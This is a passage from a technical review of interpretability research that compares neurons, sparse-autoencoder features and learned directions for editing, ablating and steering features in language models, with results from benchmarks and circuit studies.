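The earlier example of two features at right angles shows how much the choice between neurons and feature directions can matter for a swap. Let the country lie along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with strength +1 for France and −1 for Japan, and the language along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with +1 for French and −1 for Japanese. Paris is then (1.41, 0) and Tokyo is (−1.41, 0). Swapping the first coordinate changes both attributes, and swapping the second changes neither. Replacing Paris's component along the country direction with Tokyo's gives (0, −1.41), which represents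 Japan as the country and French as the language.

Huang and colleagues trained a mask that selects which of the 4,096 coordinates to swap, using examples of the correct new answers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the same examples to learn directions. They also trained a version of each method that aims to preserve the other attributes as well. For the SAE, they selected the features that a simple classifier used to predict the attribute. The table gives results on entities that weren't in the training data. The first column averages over all five types of entity, and the others are for cities.

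| Units swapped | Overall score | Country: Cause | Country: Iso | Language: Cause | Language: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 48.6 | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 |
| Coordinates | 52.2 | 70.6 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 42.9 |
| Learned directions | 56.5 | 83.8 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 36.3 |
| Coordinates, trained to preserve the rest | 53.7 | 73.0 | 58.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 |
| Learned directions, trained to preserve the rest | 60.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

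The language results in the last two rows make the best comparison, because both methods had the same supervision and changed the language about equally often. Swapping coordinates changed the other attributes 43% of the time, while swapping directions changed them 14% of the time. Both figures include the few questions the model gets wrong without any intervention. This is good evidence that directions can be more specific than coordinates when both have the same effect on the target. The advantage doesn't fully carry over to new wordings, though. On new prompts about familiar cities, swapping directions changed the language in only 20% of cases, compared with 32% for coordinates.

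The SAE scored 48.6 overall, hardly better than an intervention that changed nothing. Such an intervention would score about 48, because the model answers about 95% of the questions correctly and half of the score is for preserving answers. The SAE was also at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues selected its features by what those features predict, but selected coordinates by the effect of swapping them. The low score could therefore come from bad features or from bad selection.

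Even the best method had trouble separating country from language. This is hard to see in the Iso score, which averages over five attributes. If swapping the country always changed the language and no other attribute, Iso would still be 80%. The score of 82.7% for country is therefore compatible with the language changing most of the time. All five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs of attributes, including latitude and longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate.

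Some of this may not be collateral damage in the usual sense. If Paris were in Japan, its inhabitants might well speak Japanese, and later layers may compute the language partly from the country. Changing the country would then change the language even if the two features were orthogonal and shared no neurons. Iso also varied by layer, rising from about 50% in layer 8 to 80% in layer 16 for the country directions, which suggests that the model gradually separates a city's attributes as it processes the name.

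### Tests in which coordinates matched SAE features

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, selected coordinates and SAE features by the same method, training the same kind of mask on each. They used 40 cities and two attributes, country and continent. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer about each attribute after swaps in layer 1. The last column gives the model's accuracy when they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and swapped nothing. It lists two values where accuracy differed between the two sets of prompts.

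| Units swapped | Changing the country: country / continent correct | Changing the continent: country / continent correct | Accuracy with copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 96 / 46 | 97 / 48 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 / 51 | 97 / 49 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 / 36 | 52 / 37 | 56, 47 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 / 24 | 81 / 24 | 67, 35 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 / 33 | 82 / 32 | 1, 0 |
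| Learned directions (DAS) | 94 / 93 | 99 / 94 | 100 |

Only the OpenAI SAE performed about as well as the plain coordinates. Averaged over the two accuracies, it scored 1 or 2 points higher in this layer and 2 or 3 points lower in layer 5. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match plain coordinates and that none comes close to learned directions.

The tie probably means that both failed. The mask swapped 89% of all coordinates to change the country and 12% to change the continent. Replacing the whole vector would always give the right country, and would give the right continent whenever the two cities share one. Replacing nothing when the aim is to change the continent would produce the same pair of scores. If somewhat under half of the test pairs share a continent, which is plausible for 40 well-known cities, those scores would be about 100 and 46, almost exactly what the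 coordinates scored. The test therefore shows that learned directions can separate the two attributes, but not that coordinates can.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting language models, compares the same three kinds of unit on other tasks. One is answering multiple-choice science questions. The hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter, and the test is whether an intervention can change one without the other. Suppose the original question has choices A to D and the fourth is right, while a second question has choices W to Z and the second is right. Transferring only the position from the second question should make the model answer B, and transferring only the letter should make it answer X.

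The other task is two-digit addition, where the intervention should transfer only the carried 1. If the model receives "no carry" from 30 + 47 while adding 17 + 25, it should answer 32 instead of 42. The table gives the percentage of interventions with the expected result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | Coordinates | SAE features | Learned directions (DAS) |
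|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 2B | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 88 (94) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2 2B | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

Coordinates did better than SAE features on every variable except the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where they were about equal. Mueller and colleagues used the same mask training for both, so the selection method can't explain the gap as it might in RAVEL. Learned directions did better than coordinates on average in five of the six rows, but in the best layer they did better in only three.

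These tests measure specificity only between the variables of one task. An intervention that correctly changes the answer's position might still ruin the model's knowledge of history without affecting the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions to find the variables. A fixed set of directions may therefore be too simple a description of some variables.

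The benchmark results conflict with those of Chen and colleagues less than it seems, because "neuron" means something different in the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues ablated neurons inside the MLP block, which are neurons in the strict sense. The RAVEL experiments used coordinates of Llama-2's residual stream, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for other entities. Chaudhary and Geiger used the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues define a neuron as a single dimension of any hidden vector, and for the tasks in the table those vectors also come from the residual stream.

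The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is no theoretical reason to treat one of its coordinates as a natural unit. When a set of coordinates does well, it is probably because the mask can select from thousands of them to produce the desired answer. The benchmarks therefore show that an SAE may be a poor way to find the right directions, but they don't measure how specific MLP neurons are.

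The studies also selected their units differently. Chen and colleagues chose neurons by attribution for the target fact alone, whereas the benchmarks trained masks directly on the effects of the intervention. A fair test would train one mask on MLP neurons and another on SAE features of the same activations, then compare the damage to unrelated facts when both interventions are equally successful on the target.

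### Errors in the SAE's copy

An SAE never copies an activation perfectly. If $\hat h$ is its copy of $h$, the error is $e = h - \hat h$. Subtracting the contribution of feature $i$ from the original activation removes only $f_i w_i$. Some experiments instead delete the feature from the copy and put the edited copy into the model, which removes

$$f_i\, w_i + e .$$

The error $e$ does not depend on the chosen feature, so any harm it causes is collateral damage, and that harm occurs even if no feature is deleted.

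The accuracies with the copy alone in GPT-2 small show how large this harm can be. In layer 1, the best SAE cost the model about 5% of its answers about cities, another cost it about half, and one cost it nearly all. In layer 5, accuracy with the copy was between 61% and 90%. (The second Apollo SAE's results in layer 1 are hard to reconcile. With its copy the model answered almost nothing correctly, yet after a swap of features it gave the intended country 86% of the time.)

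The SAE's copying error affects another result of Chen and colleagues. Before the erasure experiment, they compared how much ablating features and ablating neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer. Removing the selected features from the residual stream lowered it by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as removing the selected neurons. Removing a single feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron. But to measure the effect of removing features, they put the SAE's edited copy into the model and compared the result with the intact model, so the feature figures include the harm done by the copying error and the neuron figures don't. The right baseline for the features would have been the model running on the unedited copy. The erasure experiment doesn't have this problem, because it changes the model's weights and runs without the SAE.

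### Features that split or absorb one another

Even without the copying error, an SAE feature may not be the right thing to remove. A large SAE may split one concept into several features, for example by representing northern and southern French cities separately. Ablating one of these features then erases only part of the intended concept.

One feature can also absorb another. Suppose an SAE has one feature for France and another for Paris. Training rewards the SAE for using few features, so on text about Paris, it can use the Paris feature to represent that the city is in France and leave the France feature inactive. Ablating the France feature then misses the information that Paris is in France, while ablating the Paris feature causes collateral damage by removing some information about France. An experimenter relying on the features' descriptions would not expect either result.

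This division of labour can vary with the random seed used in training. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) measured how this affects ablations. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, differing only in random seed, and matched each sampled feature to one in each of the other SAEs so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. The models were the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP.

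Li ablated a feature and its counterpart separately, subtracting only their contributions so that copying errors played no part. If $\delta$ is the change in the encoder's output from the first ablation and $\delta'$ the change from the second, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} ,$$

summed over a set of images. An ablation carries over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A second ablation with exactly the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

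Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li randomly shuffled the counterparts or used an SAE whose directions stayed random. Trained SAEs therefore find something that recurs, but in every setting at least 30% of ablations had a noticeably different effect when repeated with another, equally good SAE. The side effects of removing "the feature for X" may thus depend on which SAE is used.

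An ablation carries over from one feature to another only if the two have similar directions and are active on the same parts of the image to a similar degree. Predictions based on what the two features add at the edited layer were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for predictions based on the similarity of their weights. Similarly, in Bal's toy network, some entries had nearly perfect directions but were never active for the matching feature.

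The proportions could be quite different in language models. Li trained the SAEs on about a million activation vectors or fewer, taken from 4,000 images. Those for one DINOv2 layer used 552 features per vector on average, which isn't very sparse.

### Choosing features by what activates them

Researchers usually pick a feature because it is active on the relevant text, but removing it may not have the relevant effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature ranked first by a standard type of discovery score barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much.

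They chose the example after seeing the results, but the pattern also held across four combinations of model and SAE. They fitted a linear predictor of the model's output from each feature's activation and used it to predict whether an ablation would raise or lower the output. It was right in only 17% to 35% of cases, while a prediction from the model's gradient, which estimates the effect of a small change in the activation, was right in 91% to 97%. The linear predictor did worse than guessing, probably in part because it uses the feature's activation only at the last token and so predicts no change if the feature is active only at earlier ones.

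They argue on theoretical grounds that observing a network on ordinary text shows how its output varies only along the combinations of activations that occur in that text. An ablation can move the activation in a direction that never varies by itself there. Two networks could behave identically on all the observed text but respond differently to that move, so no score calculated from the observations alone can determine the ablation's effect.

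The selection method matters when comparing features with neurons because knowledge-neuron attribution uses gradients, whereas Chen and colleagues chose features by activation. Their features might have done even better if selected by their effects. Features may also lose a comparison only because the wrong ones were selected, as could have happened in RAVEL.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that the choice of feature can matter a lot when an experimenter amplifies one to make a model write about a concept. The paper distinguishes features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly promote certain words in the output, and finds that few do both. In Gemma-2, amplifying a feature that detects the word "primary" had no visible effect on the topic at moderate strength. At high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the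 previous word had been "primary".

In Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with a strong effect on the output raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing with earlier published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Even their unfiltered features beat those scores, so part of the improvement came from other differences in their set-up.

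### Off-target effects of steering

Steering tests can also count the changes the experimenter didn't want. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) did this for a model that writes reports on medical images. A language model compared the reports before and after steering and scored changes related to the feature separately from all others. Overall, steering produced more off-target changes than on-target ones. For one of the more successful features, 27.4% of cases showed both kinds. Not every off-target change is an error, since a steered report sometimes described the image in detail where the original only noted no change.

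Counting right and wrong answers avoids this ambiguity. *CorrSteer* (2025) steers a model with SAE features whose activity correlates with correct answers. On the knowledge test MMLU, one version of the method changed 879 of Gemma-2 2B's answers, 697 for the better and 182 for the worse. Fine-tuning reached a similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, a larger share of them for the worse. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the steered model gained 51 correct answers and lost 40, a loss that the small net improvement doesn't show.

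Experimenters may be able to avoid the features with the worst side effects without trying each one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measured how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts and how much steering it disturbs other features. Simple statistics of the feature, computed before steering, partly predicted both. But the useful statistics differed between models and between SAEs, so an experimenter would have to measure the side effects of some features in each new SAE before predicting the rest.

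## Neurons against feature directions in task circuits

A task circuit is the set of units that an attribution method finds responsible for a task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can build circuits from neurons or from SAE features and compare the two. If superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, a neuron circuit should need many more units than a feature circuit, and ablating the neuron circuit should do more harm to other tasks. These are separate predictions, because even a small circuit can matter to many tasks.

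### Feature circuits in a small model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared the sizes of neuron circuits and feature circuits in Pythia-70M. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that matched the subject in number. They paired each phrase with a version whose subject had the other number. They scored each unit by how much the model's preference between the two verb forms changed when the unit took its value from the paired phrase. Measuring this exactly would mean running the model once for every unit, so they estimated it with integrated gradients.

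To judge a circuit $C$, let $m(C)$ be the model's average preference for the correct verb when every unit outside $C$ is mean-ablated. If $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, the circuit's share of the performance is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Faithfulness is $F(C)$, which equals 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Completeness is $F(M \setminus C)$, the share of the performance that remains when the experimenter ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Its best value is 0, despite the name. Suppose the preference for the correct verb is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

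Feature circuits with fewer than 100 units explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. Eliminating the model's ability to choose the right verb required ablating only a few features, compared with hundreds of neurons.

Some of this advantage arises because Marks and colleagues let a circuit include the SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit. Each error is a vector of 512 numbers, so one such unit can have the effect of many coordinates. They acknowledge that these units aren't fairly comparable with neurons. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, the feature circuits could no longer reach the model's full performance.

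Their "neurons" were also coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs, like the units that RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tested.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used ablation to change what a classifier relies on. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

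The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at what each one responds to and which words it promotes, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. They call this procedure SHIFT. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because almost none were interpretable. Instead, they used labels from the balanced test data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and chose 55 features in the same way for comparison.

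The table gives the results in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 means it no longer relied on gender. The last two columns are original calculations from the profession and gender columns, assuming four equal groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
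|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by inspection | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

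(The worst-group figure of 62.9 doesn't fit the rest of its row. With four equal groups, another group would need an accuracy above 100%.)

Ablating features removed nearly all of the reliance on gender, while ablating neurons removed less than half. Because the two ablations had unequal effects on the target, these results don't show that ablating neurons did more collateral damage. Marks and colleagues ablated 55 units in each case, although their agreement experiments suggest that many coordinates are needed to match the effect of one feature. They also set the features to zero but the neurons to their means.

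Ablating features lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses by about 7 points, to about the same level as the classifier trained on balanced data. The original classifier did better on these groups because it could use gender to predict profession, so the loss seems to come from ignoring gender rather than from collateral damage. On female professors and male nurses, the ablated classifier was still 9 points less accurate than the one trained on balanced data. Some of that gap comes from remaining reliance on gender, and some may come from damage to features that help recognise a profession.

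The gender features were also unusually easy to find. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that ablating only the 10 features in the embedding layer gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76% for ablating all 55 features. A feature in the embedding layer depends only on the current token, so most of the improvement came from something close to deleting gendered words. The experiment provides little evidence about MLP neurons, since the embedding layer has none.

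### Counting activations instead of outputs

Arora and colleagues repeated the verb-agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons in the strict sense. They found circuits using 300 pairs of phrases per sentence type and evaluated them on 40 other pairs. These circuits differ in size from circuits of MLP output coordinates by a factor of 100 (see the first section), which is a larger gap than the one between features and coordinates in Pythia-70M. The choice of coordinates could therefore explain much of the earlier disadvantage of neurons.

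Circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with another attribution method, RelP (relevance patching). It scores a unit $v$ by

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial\, m_{\text{rep}}(x)}{\partial v} ,$$

where $x$ is the original phrase, $x'$ is its pair, and $m_{\text{rep}}$ is the model's preference calculated through a replacement model. The replacement gives exactly the same outputs on $x$, but treats some quantities as constants when calculating gradients. These include the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the weights that attention gives to each token. Gradients then follow the contributions that units actually made on this phrase and ignore how a small change would have shifted attention.

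Gated neurons need one more correction. RelP writes their activation $\sigma(g)\,u$ as $a = s\,g\,u$ and holds the factor $s$ constant. Multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding up gives

$$g\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = 2a ,$$

so every pass through such a neuron would double the credit given to earlier units. RelP halves the gradient at this point, which keeps the total credit constant from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass through the model, whereas the integrated gradients in this comparison needed ten.

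With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, performing about as well as circuits of features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Neurons still outperformed output coordinates when Arora and colleagues found circuits without paired phrases, and also in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the Gemma models, neuron circuits performed close to SAE circuits even with integrated gradients.

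In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, each feature occupied 50 neurons, so a task that depended on four features would need up to 200 neurons. For verb agreement, the neuron and feature circuits are about equal in size, which suggests that each feature lies on few neurons or that the SAEs split the features into many entries. Grammatical number is common and important in nearly all text, and important features in toy networks tend to have neurons of their own. Rarer features could be spread across many more neurons.

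### Small circuits can still be shared

Neither faithfulness nor completeness measures damage to other tasks. The whole model, treated as one circuit, has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0, although ablating it destroys performance on every task. Smaller circuits have the same problem, because a neuron that every task depends on can improve both scores on verb agreement as much as a neuron used only for verb agreement.

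Two neurons that Arora and colleagues found show that this is a real concern. One, in layer 19, takes negative values on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive values are less consistent but seem to mark plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Zeroing this neuron to disrupt English agreement would therefore also change the model's activations on Portuguese text. The other, in layer 30, is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Both fit the earlier finding that a gated neuron can represent two features, one for each sign.

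Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the model's circuit for this question, they found small groups of neurons for concepts such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected from a specific intervention. Scaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. They recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city, so this experiment can't show whether the neuron also matters for unrelated text.

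### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the harm to other tasks directly. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification, the task from the earlier sentences about Mary and John
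- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in a passage
- science exam questions from the easy part of a benchmark called ARC
- harder science questions from the same benchmark

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the neurons selected for at least half of the examples. They zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks, using 200 new questions for each. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

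$$\Delta_A^A - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

The gap is near zero if other tasks' circuits matter as much to the task as its own. For comparison, Li and Subramani repeated the procedure with whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The table gives the average gap in percentage points of accuracy. EAP-IG is a version of integrated gradients.

| Units and ablation | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
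| Neurons, zero ablation | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Neurons, mean ablation | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Heads and blocks, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Heads and blocks, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 |

Neuron circuits are clearly more specific than circuits of heads and blocks. In the Gemma models, this is partly due to circuit size. Gemma-2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 23 units. With EAP-IG, over 90% of those units were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits must therefore share most of their units, and ablating either one removes most of the model's MLP blocks, so a gap near zero is unsurprising.

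The choice of attribution method affects which neurons are selected more than it affects specificity. On average, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 16% of their combined neurons, yet the two methods gave similar gaps. Neither circuit should therefore be treated as the definitive set of neurons for a task.

The larger gap under mean ablation suggests that some of the harm to other tasks came from setting activations to zero, which is an unusual value for them. But Li and Subramani took the means from altered versions of the prompts for the task they were testing, and such means can hide real damage as well as remove the artefact caused by zeroing.

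### Limits of the neuron circuits

A task's neuron circuit contains few of the neurons the model uses on a given example. In the median case, it covered 3.9% of an example's own circuit with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. For heads and blocks, the corresponding figures were 88.6% and 78.4%. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuit for the harder science questions had only about 170 neurons, while each question's own circuit had about 24,000. Neurons that recur across questions on many subjects are unlikely to hold the knowledge needed for one of them. The measured specificity may therefore be that of neurons for answering this type of question, and a circuit for the underlying knowledge could be much less specific.

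Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy unchanged, possibly because the circuit contained only MLP neurons, while earlier work on GPT-2 Small traced the task to attention heads. An experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2 2B suggests another explanation. Ablating the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the highest-scoring 10% of features for each sentence lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

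The specificity gap can also be large when collateral damage is large. If a task loses 60 points when its own circuit is ablated and 30 when other tasks' circuits are ablated, its gap is 30, the same as if it had lost 30 and 0. This matters in Gemma-2 2B, where ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's circuit removed an average of 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, which is a lot of damage for circuits that are supposed to be specific.

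Including related tasks inflates the average for the science questions. For example, if ablating the circuit for easy questions lowered performance on the harder ones by 70%, and ablating each of the other four circuits lowered it by 18%, the average drop would be about 28%.

Ablating the same number of random neurons would do less harm. The largest circuit, for the colour questions, had about 6,900 neurons. The published figures imply that ablating that many random neurons removed at most 11% of the model's accuracy on this task. Ablating the other five circuits removed more than twice as much, although they contained only about 1,200 neurons on average. Those 1,200 neurons are 0.5% of the model's total, so by the $d/n$ rule, removing them should weaken an unrelated feature by only about 0.5% on average. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from neurons that carry a feature several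 tasks use, or that many tasks depend on heavily, rather than from the diffuse effect that superposition predicts.

### SAE features with the same specificity

Li and Subramani then built circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2 2B. They used one SAE for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers, and each SAE had about 16,000 features. They kept the SAEs' reconstruction error fixed and added it back, so the model's outputs stayed the same until they ablated a feature. This kept the error from counting as part of the ablation's effect, as it had in some of the earlier experiments.

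The average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, and the two differed by at most 8 points on any task. This comparison is better matched than the one with the gender classifier, because ablating either kind of circuit did similar damage to the circuit's own task. If the harm to other tasks came mainly from neurons that carry several unrelated features, ablating features should have avoided much of it. It didn't, which suggests that the tasks depend on some of the same features or that the SAE features are themselves too broad.

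The test still compared neurons and features from different activations. The neurons were inside the MLP blocks, while the features came from the residual stream, which also contains attention's output. The SAEs also left between 6% and 53% of the variance on these prompts unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this error fixed, so ablating features could not change it. This may have protected the other tasks as well as the target.

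Feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which averaged 2,242 neurons. But the selection rule makes a difference of about this size likely. For each example, Li and Subramani selected 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000, but only 10% of the features whose activation differed between the original and the altered prompt, or about 1,100 to 3,100. They had therefore already selected 8 to 22 times as many neurons as features for a single example. The result shows that 226 features can do what 2,242 neurons do, but not that the neuron circuit had to be so large.

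### Whether six tasks can reveal diffuse damage

Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between the neuron circuits of most pairs of tasks, but this can also occur under superposition. They measured overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either circuit. In the example with 1,000 neurons, where erasing one feature weakened the others by 5% on average, this ratio is only about 0.03 for two features' neurons (2.5 shared out of 97.5). A neuron that carries 2% of a feature may also score too low to enter the circuit of a task that uses the feature.

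Accuracy is a poor measure of damage this small. In Gemma-2 2B, the average neuron circuit contains 0.9% of all neurons, so the $d/n$ rule predicts that an unrelated feature loses about 0.9% of its strength. A loss of that size would change an answer only if two options were almost tied. With 200 questions per task, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, so a real effect on a few answers would be hard to distinguish from chance.

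Tests on the six tasks could also miss severe damage to rare features. Suppose an ablation destroys one feature in every 1,000, chosen at random, and each task depends on 20 features that no other task needs. The six tasks then test 120 features, and the chance that all of them survive is $0.999^{120}$, or about 89%. In a model with 100,000 features, the ablation would destroy about 100, usually without changing any of the six scores.

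Choosing dissimilar tasks helps in one respect, because interference in toy networks is strongest between features that never occur together. But three of the six tasks use multiple-choice questions, and two of those come from the same benchmark. None of the tasks involves writing a longer text, where small errors could build up.

Larger circuits were less specific, as expected if small losses add up. When Li and Subramani selected 30% of neurons per example instead of 10%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. However, the extra neurons had lower attribution scores, so they may have been less relevant to the target. The gap must also shrink once ablating a task's own circuit has removed all its accuracy, because only the damage from the other circuits can still grow.

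## Networks and edits in which features share neurons less

Changing how much features share neurons would test the cause of the damage more directly than the experiments so far, which left the sharing unchanged. If ablation does damage because features share neurons, it should do less damage in a network trained to keep the target's features on neurons of their own. Several groups have built such networks, often to make dangerous knowledge easy to delete.

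### Choosing which neurons learn from which text

To train a network, one measures its loss on a text and works backwards through the units to find how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, altered this backward step so that chosen text trains only chosen neurons. If the output of unit $v$ feeds into units $u$, the routed gradient of the loss $L$ on text $z$ is

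$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v} .$$

Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an $\alpha$ to 0 blocks learning through that connection. The forward computation stays the same, so all neurons still take part in the model's predictions.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed the words typical of these stories to the added neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned the model very briefly on 64 other stories to repair some of the damage.

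This worked even when only some of the forest stories were labelled. In that case, it raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering (training a new model without the labelled stories) did. Filtering leaves the unlabelled forest stories in the training data. Under routing, the added neurons had learned features that also helped with the unlabelled stories, so the rest of the network had smaller errors to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

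When every forest story had a label, filtering withstood retraining best. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is an ordinary unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its activations on the target text. It raised the loss most at first, but retraining on 64 forest stories undid most of the effect.

The deletion also harmed other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed. In one example, the model continued a story about a kind girl named Lily with "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

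A control model had the same added neurons but no routing, and deleting them had a negligible effect. If the layers had the usual width of four times the residual stream, the added neurons made up about 3% of each layer, so by the $d/n$ rule other features would have lost only about 3% of their strength. Routing therefore made the deletion remove the target, but it also added some damage elsewhere rather than reducing it.

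The damage to other text was much worse in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted these neurons, fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps, and then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining it on two virology texts. The table gives the loss at each stage.

| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After both rounds of retraining |
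|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone harmed general text slightly more than virology. Routing restricted where the virology words could be learned, but general text trained every neuron, including the 80 meant for virology. In the final column, the remaining rise is 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on general text. The 32 steps used about 4 million tokens, compared with 13 billion in the original training, so most of the general damage was probably a disruption that other layers could adjust to, not a loss of knowledge.

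### Training the rest of the network to do without them

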